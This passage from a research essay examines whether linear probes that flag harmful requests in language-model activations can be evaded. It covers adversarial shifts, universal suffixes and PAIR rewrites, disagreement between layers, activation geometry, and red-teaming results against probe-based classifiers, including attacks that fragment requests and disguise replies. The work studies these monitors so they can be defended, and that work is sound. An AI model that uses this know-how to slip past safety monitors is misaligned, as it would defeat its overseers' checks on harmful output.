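Even the remaining 0.268 may partly reflect the data, because the early probe separated two collections of harmless text better than it separated harmful requests from harmless ones. The study also used different inputs for each probe here, so the figures show which requests are vulnerable at both depths but not how often a single input evades both probes.

### When early and late layers disagree

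Images that fool a network's final classifier don't always fool probes at earlier layers. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) trained a linear probe at each layer of ResNet152, an image network, and then altered images to fool its final classifier. Probes at most layers remained nearly as accurate. The probability of the wrong class rose only at the last few layers, so early and late probes classified the altered images differently.

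They also altered images to fool the probe at one chosen layer. That probe's accuracy fell to zero, but the layers behaved like three groups (early, middle and late), and images altered to fool probes in one group generally didn't fool probes in the others. It is surprising that images that fooled the middle probes didn't fool the late ones, since everything the late layers receive passes through the middle layers. This can happen, as in the example of the layer that copies a coordinate, when a shift lowers the middle probe's score along a direction that later layers make little use of.

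*Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) describes a more gradual change in image networks, where the features of altered images drift from the right class to the wrong one over many layers. It likewise found that the last layers were the least reliable.

These cases show that probes don't always fail together, but each alteration targeted only one classifier. When Bailey and colleagues targeted 52 probes on an image classifier together, they fooled most of them at once. Both results are possible if the traced-back normals of distant layers are nearly orthogonal. A shift aimed at one layer then has little effect on the others, but a somewhat longer shift can still affect them all.

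Disagreement between probes at different layers could be a warning sign in language models, but only for inputs that leave some layers undisturbed. PAIR prompts don't seem to leave any undisturbed. In *HARC*, they lowered the harm reading most at the early and late layers. One likely reason is that PAIR rewrites the request itself, so even the first layers receive different words. A suffix leaves the words of the request in place, so disagreement may be more likely with suffixes, especially between probes that read different tokens.

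### Measurements that could separate the explanations

Two experiments would distinguish the three explanations. In the first, researchers would run the same harmful request with and without the universal addition. In the run with the addition, they would replace the activation at the probes' token in one middle layer with the activation from the other run, then let the later layers run as usual. In the second, they would train two probes at every layer, one on ordinary data and one on closely matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, and test both with the addition present.

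| Explanation | After restoring one layer | Ordinary and matched probes |
|---|---|---|
| The stream carries one shift forward | Later probes recover and stay recovered | Both kinds fail |
| Attention brings in less about the request | Later probes recover briefly, then their scores fall again | Both kinds fail |
| The probes learned the same shortcut | Either result is possible | Only the ordinary probes fail |

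Researchers would need to set a separate threshold for each probe and report its result separately. They would also need to repeat the restoration at several layers, because a shift may enter the residual stream after the layer they first choose.

Neither experiment would directly show whether the layers share one feature. To test that, researchers could trace every probe's normal back to the same early layer and compute the singular values of the resulting matrix, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did for the boundaries near different images. One dominant singular value would mean that all the probes respond to nearly the same change at that layer. Several large ones would mean that the input had evaded probes relying on different features. The result would be informative about universal inputs only if it held across many harmful requests.

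## How far apart harmful and harmless representations are

How far apart harmful and harmless requests lie in activation space depends on how we measure distance. A small shift that hides most harmful requests from a probe does not by itself show that the two classes are close together. The class gap, the margin, the separation d' and AUROC can lead to different conclusions about the same activations, and none of them gives the smallest shift that a real input can produce.

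### An idealised activation space

Suppose harmful and harmless representations lie in a space with 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama 3.1 8B. Within each class, every coordinate varies independently, following a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the class means are 6σ apart. The best linear probe points from the harmless mean to the harmful one, and its boundary lies halfway between them.

| Measure | Value |
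|---|---|
| Class gap | 6σ |
| Margin of the harmful mean | 3σ |
| Separation (d') | 6 |
| AUROC | 0.99999 |
| Typical distance between two harmful requests | 90.5σ |
| Typical distance between a harmful and a harmless request | 90.7σ |

The probe ranks almost every pair correctly, yet a harmful request is hardly any closer to other harmful requests than to harmless ones, because the distance between two requests combines their differences in all 4,096 coordinates. Two requests of the same class are typically √(2 × 4,096)σ, or about 90.5σ, apart, where σ is the standard deviation of each coordinate within a class. For two requests of different classes, the 6σ gap between the classes raises this only to √(8,192 + 36)σ, or about 90.7σ. That increase of 0.2σ is hard to detect because distances vary by about σ from pair to pair. The probe is unaffected because it measures only one direction,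 along which the gap is 6σ and the spread within each class is σ.

Direction matters just as much for a shift. A random shift of length 6σ typically moves a request by 6σ/√4,096, or about 0.09σ, along w. A shift of the same length directly against w moves the harmful mean onto the harmless mean. A shift of 3σ against w hides half of the harmful requests, and 4.3σ hides 90%, although both shifts are less than a twentieth of the distance between two typical harmful requests. A well-chosen shift can therefore be far shorter than random noise with the same effect, as it was for image classifiers, even when the classes hardly overlap.

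AUROC barely changes when well-separated classes move closer together, as they did at the template's last token in fine-tuned models. Here, halving the class gap to 3σ halves d' but lowers AUROC only to 0.983. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found the same effect when they transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment between models. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probes' above-chance AUROC but only 65% to 79% of their d'.

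### Unequal spread

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. One way to summarise this is the participation ratio, which *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) defines as

(λ_1 + λ_2 + …)² / (λ_1² + λ_2² + …)

where λ_i is the variance along the i-th principal component. It gives the number of equally active dimensions that would produce the same ratio. In the idealised space it is 4,096. If one direction held half the variance and the others shared the rest equally, it would be about 4.

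Measurements on real models fall between these extremes. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the most variable coordinate held about 9% of the total variance on average, and the top five about 19%, compared with 0.02% and 0.12% in the idealised space. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), one or two components explain 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of some models, while other models need hundreds of components at every depth.

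A direction that holds half the variance accounts for half the typical squared distance between requests, even if it is unrelated to harm. A large variance along such an unrelated direction can therefore be enough to make harmful and harmless requests look close relative to the typical distance between requests.

Cosine similarity can be misleading for a related reason. *COSMIC* (2025), a method for finding refusal directions, selects the layers where harmful and harmless activations have the lowest cosine similarity. It reports unusually high similarity in Gemma-2-27B-IT and suggests that this could make a good refusal direction hard to extract. But adding the same vector, of length 640σ, to every activation in the idealised space would give any two requests a cosine similarity of about 0.99 without changing the class gap, d' or AUROC. High similarity may therefore mean only that all the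 activations share a large component.

Directions with little variance can still affect what a model does. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) compared how concentrated the variance is with how many dimensions later computation needs. The number of dimensions needed was high in all three model families studied. A gap between harmful and harmless representations could therefore affect the model's behavior even if it is tiny compared with the overall variation.

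### Why the mean difference and the probe can point different ways

In the idealised space, the difference between the class means is also the best probe direction. With unequal or correlated spread, the two usually differ. If both classes follow bell curves with the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together, the best linear probe has weights

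w ∝ Σ⁻¹ (μ_harmful − μ_harmless)

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which requests of the same class vary a lot. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) shows that w is parallel to the mean difference only if the mean difference is an eigenvector of Σ, which means that variation along it is uncorrelated with variation in every perpendicular direction.

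For example, suppose an activation has two independent coordinates with standard deviations of 10 and 1. The harmless mean is (0, 0) and the harmful mean is (6, 3). The best probe direction is then (6/100, 3/1) = (0.06, 3), which has a cosine of 0.46 with the mean difference.

| Direction | Gap between means | Spread within a class | d' | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference (6, 3) | 6.7 | 9.0 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
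| Best probe (0.06, 3) | 3.1 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 0.98 |

The better direction has less than half the gap, but it separates the classes far better because its spread is so much smaller. Sadeghi and Becker measured a similar contrast in versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They computed a series of directions, from one adjusted for covariance to the plain mean difference. For truthfulness and sentiment, AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 along the best adjusted direction and 0.60 to 0.89 along the mean difference.

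The angle between the mean-difference and probe directions varies widely between studies. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared prompts that call for reasoning with prompts that call for factual recall in Qwen3-0.6B, and found an average cosine of 0.85 across layers. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared questions that Qwen3-1.7B declined with questions it answered wrongly, and found a cosine of 0.46.

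Kazei traced the disagreement to covariance. The mean difference lay almost entirely in the plane of the two leading principal components, where activations for the wrong answers varied most. Only 47% of the probe direction's length lay in that plane. The two cosines show how much the directions can differ, but neither study measured the difference for harmfulness.

Overlap between the classes may also increase the angle. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found cosines of 0.94 to 0.99 for compassion in two models and for honesty in one of them. For honesty in the other model, where the classes were harder to separate, the cosine was 0.80. Overlap can't be the whole explanation, since Nabi found the lowest cosines in the middle layers, where AUROC was already close to 1. With 400 prompts and 1,024 dimensions, many directions can separate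 the classes almost perfectly, and a fitting procedure picks one of them.

The direction a probe learns can depend on which examples it is trained on. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fitted each of 150 probes five times, leaving out a different part of the data each time. The median cosine between the weight vectors of each probe's two least similar versions was 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in the other, compared with 0.99 in both models for the mean differences. The probe weights had a median cosine of only 0.23 to 0.30 with a direction nearly identical to the mean difference.

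Adjusting for covariance may matter less for harm. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) computed a covariance-adjusted direction at every layer to separate harmful from safe prompts. Using these directions instead of mean differences raised their detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by only 0.5 to 0.8 points out of 100. But their detector combines seven features of the readings across layers, so it may partly compensate for a poor direction at any one layer.

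### What the angle does to distance

If the mean-difference and probe directions have a cosine of c, the distance between the class means along the probe direction is c times the full distance between them. When the probe's boundary is halfway between the means, the harmful mean's distance from the boundary is half of that, or about 43% of the full distance when c = 0.85 and 23% when c = 0.46. A probe can therefore separate the classes better than the mean difference does and still be evaded by a shorter shift.

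A shift that evades the probe may still leave the activation some distance from the harmless mean. The cosine between w and the difference between the class means is 0.46. If we move the harmful mean against w until its score equals that of the harmless mean, the distance between them is still √(1 − 0.46²) ≈ 0.89 times what it was. The model may therefore process the two points differently even though the probe gives them the same score.

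Which shift is shortest also depends on the units. If we measure length in each direction relative to the spread in that direction, the shortest route across the probe's boundary is along the mean difference instead of w. This may partly explain why Sadeghi and Becker found that directions closer to the mean difference usually changed the model's behaviour more. They compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. For truthfulness, the best probe direction changed the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the two worked about equally well, though this depended partly on the choice of texts. A shift that is very effective against a probe may therefore affect the model much less.

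Even the class gap depends on which requests we compare. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed the mean difference between harmful requests that a model refused and harmless ones that it answered. The direction of this difference was stable, since directions computed from small random subsets of the data had a mean cosine of 0.96 with it. But the direction between harmless requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered was almost perpendicular to the first, with a cosine of about 0.10. The gap between refused and answered requests therefore can't be used as a substitute for the gap between harmful and harmless ones.

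### Reversed rankings in a probe audit

Li and colleagues audited probes on four chat models using eleven requirements, which they call gates. Eight concern prediction, such as whether a probe works on new categories of harm. Two concern causal claims, and the last records how much a limited perturbation of the activations lowers AUROC.

A logistic-regression probe at the last token of the prompt gave the best predictive result. It predicted whether Llama 3.1 8B would give an unsafe reply with an AUROC of 0.983, or 0.973 when the test included only harmful requests. On the other three models, AUROC was 0.889 to 0.938. If the probe's scores for safe and unsafe cases are normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.983 means the two averages are 3.0 standard deviations apart (d' = 3.0). The average unsafe case would then be 1.5 standard deviations from a boundary halfway between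 them.

In the perturbation test, by contrast, AUROC fell to between 0.000 and 0.002 when the perturbation was a tenth as long as the activation. This happened in all ten configurations of model and random seed that Li and colleagues attacked. An AUROC that low means that the scores ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. Reversing the scores would rank nearly all of the pairs correctly, so the low AUROC doesn't mean that the activations had lost the information.

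The two results come from different probes. Li and colleagues attacked the difference between a harm score and a refusal score, not the probe that reached 0.983. Before the attack, that difference had an AUROC of only 0.39 to 0.70 on the 200 test requests, and in six of the ten configurations it was below 0.5, which is worse than chance.

The audit doesn't report a class gap to compare with the perturbation, but the idealised space allows a rough estimate. If the origin is near the overall mean, a typical activation is about 64σ long, so a tenth of its length is 6.4σ, which is more than the 6σ class gap. The attack computed a separate perturbation for each activation and used that activation's label to choose the direction. If it moved each class 6.4σ toward the other, d' would change from 6 to −6.8, and AUROC would fall from almost 1 to almost 0. Even an excellent probe on well-separated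 classes would therefore fail this test. If real activations share a large component, as they may in Gemma-2-27B-IT, a tenth of their length could be several times the class gap.

The test also doesn't measure universal evasion, because the attack had to perturb the two classes differently to reverse the probe's ranking. A single shift applied to every activation would leave a linear probe's ranking unchanged. However, there was some evidence that different probes share weaknesses. In six configurations, Li and colleagues could test the perturbations on a second harm probe at the same layer, and its AUROC fell by 27 to 50 percentage points. The perturbations were so long that we would expect this drop even if the two probes' directions overlapped only modestly.

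### Red-teaming with text

Detectors did much better when people attacked with text. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on activations from all layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded.

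The all-layer probe almost matched a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, and did better than a classifier about a third of that size. Probes that used fewer layers let more attacks through. But the all-layer probe had a higher false-alarm rate than the separate classifiers on harmless scientific requests, a drawback that can't be seen in the overall refusal rate.

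The use of text does not explain the whole difference from the audit. The 7,000 exchanges were a fixed set, so nobody had searched for inputs that evade this particular probe. The probe also monitored the model's reply as the model generated it, and a flag at any point counted as a successful defence, so an attacker had to hide the harm in the answer as well as in the request. Cunningham and colleagues also started with a strong probe, whereas the scores in the audit were often no better than chance.

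A later test came closer to a deliberate attack on a probe. Cunningham and colleagues built a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which a probe monitors every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second classifier. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts to break it over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. No attack got it to answer all eight at that level.

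This is useful evidence about probes because the second classifier receives only what the probe passes on. An input that kept the probe's score low enough throughout a harmful answer would have evaded the whole system. But the probe sent about 5.5% of real traffic to the second classifier, so its threshold was far lower than a probe could use if it refused requests by itself. The model's own refusals may also have stopped some attacks that the probe missed. The result shows that universal evasion by text was hard to find in this system, but it doesn't measure the distance between the harmful and harmless classes.

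### What text can reach

Changing the text can easily move an activation a long way. In the idealised space, replacing one request with an unrelated one typically moves it by about 90σ, fifteen times the class gap. Evasion is harder because the input must move activations in a particular direction while leaving enough of the request intact for the model to answer it.

A short piece of text can reach very little of activation space. Kazei gives the vocabulary of Qwen3-1.7B as about 152,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10^104 possible additions of 20 tokens. To have a point within half a radius of every location in a 4,096-dimensional ball, we would need at least 2^4,096, or about 10^1,233, points. Most activations in such a ball are therefore more than half a radius from any that a 20-token addition could produce.

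An attacker doesn't need to reach most activations, though, because any point on the harmless side of the boundary will do. Suppose, unrealistically, that each addition shifts the activation by a random vector of the same length. The best of a million additions would move it about 8% of that length against w, so covering a margin of 3σ would take shifts about 40σ long. The best of all 10^104 additions would move it about a third of the length, so with shifts of only 9σ an evasion text could exist, even though no feasible random search would find it.

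Real additions don't produce random shifts, and a search that uses the model's gradients can do much better than random trials. The calculation still helps interpret Bailey and colleagues' failed search for a universal input made of tokens. Such an input may not exist, or it may be too rare for their method to find.

Attackers are also limited by the need to preserve the request, because text that hides it from a monitor can make it harder for the model to answer well. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect in Claude Opus 4 using two attacks that split a request into fragments and disguised the reply. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. This difference suggests that the loss in accuracy isn't fixed, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that preserve more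 of the model's ability.

### From "easily evaded" to "close together"

In the two-coordinate example, easy evasion doesn't mean that harmful and harmless representations are close together. A shift of about 1.6 against the probe direction brings the harmful mean to the boundary, although the class means are 6.7 apart and the probe's AUROC is 0.98. The short shift shows that the harmful mean is close to this probe's boundary, but not that harmful and harmless requests overlap or that the model has trouble telling them apart.

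The connection is even weaker for text, because what an input can change depends on how information moves through the model. A suffix can't affect a probe that reads only the request's tokens, even if the gap between the classes there is tiny. At the final token, a suffix that draws attention away from the request could move the activation to the harmless side, however large the gap normally is.

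To find out whether a universal input works because harmful and harmless representations are close together, researchers would need to measure the shift it causes. They could add the input to both kinds of request and record how far each class moves along w, as a fraction of the original gap between the classes. If most harmful requests cross the boundary after moving only a small fraction of the gap, they were already close to it. If both classes move the same distance in the same direction, the gap hasn't changed, and a new threshold would restore detection. If the harmful requests cross most of the gap while the harmless ones don't move, the classes were far apart and the input brought them together.
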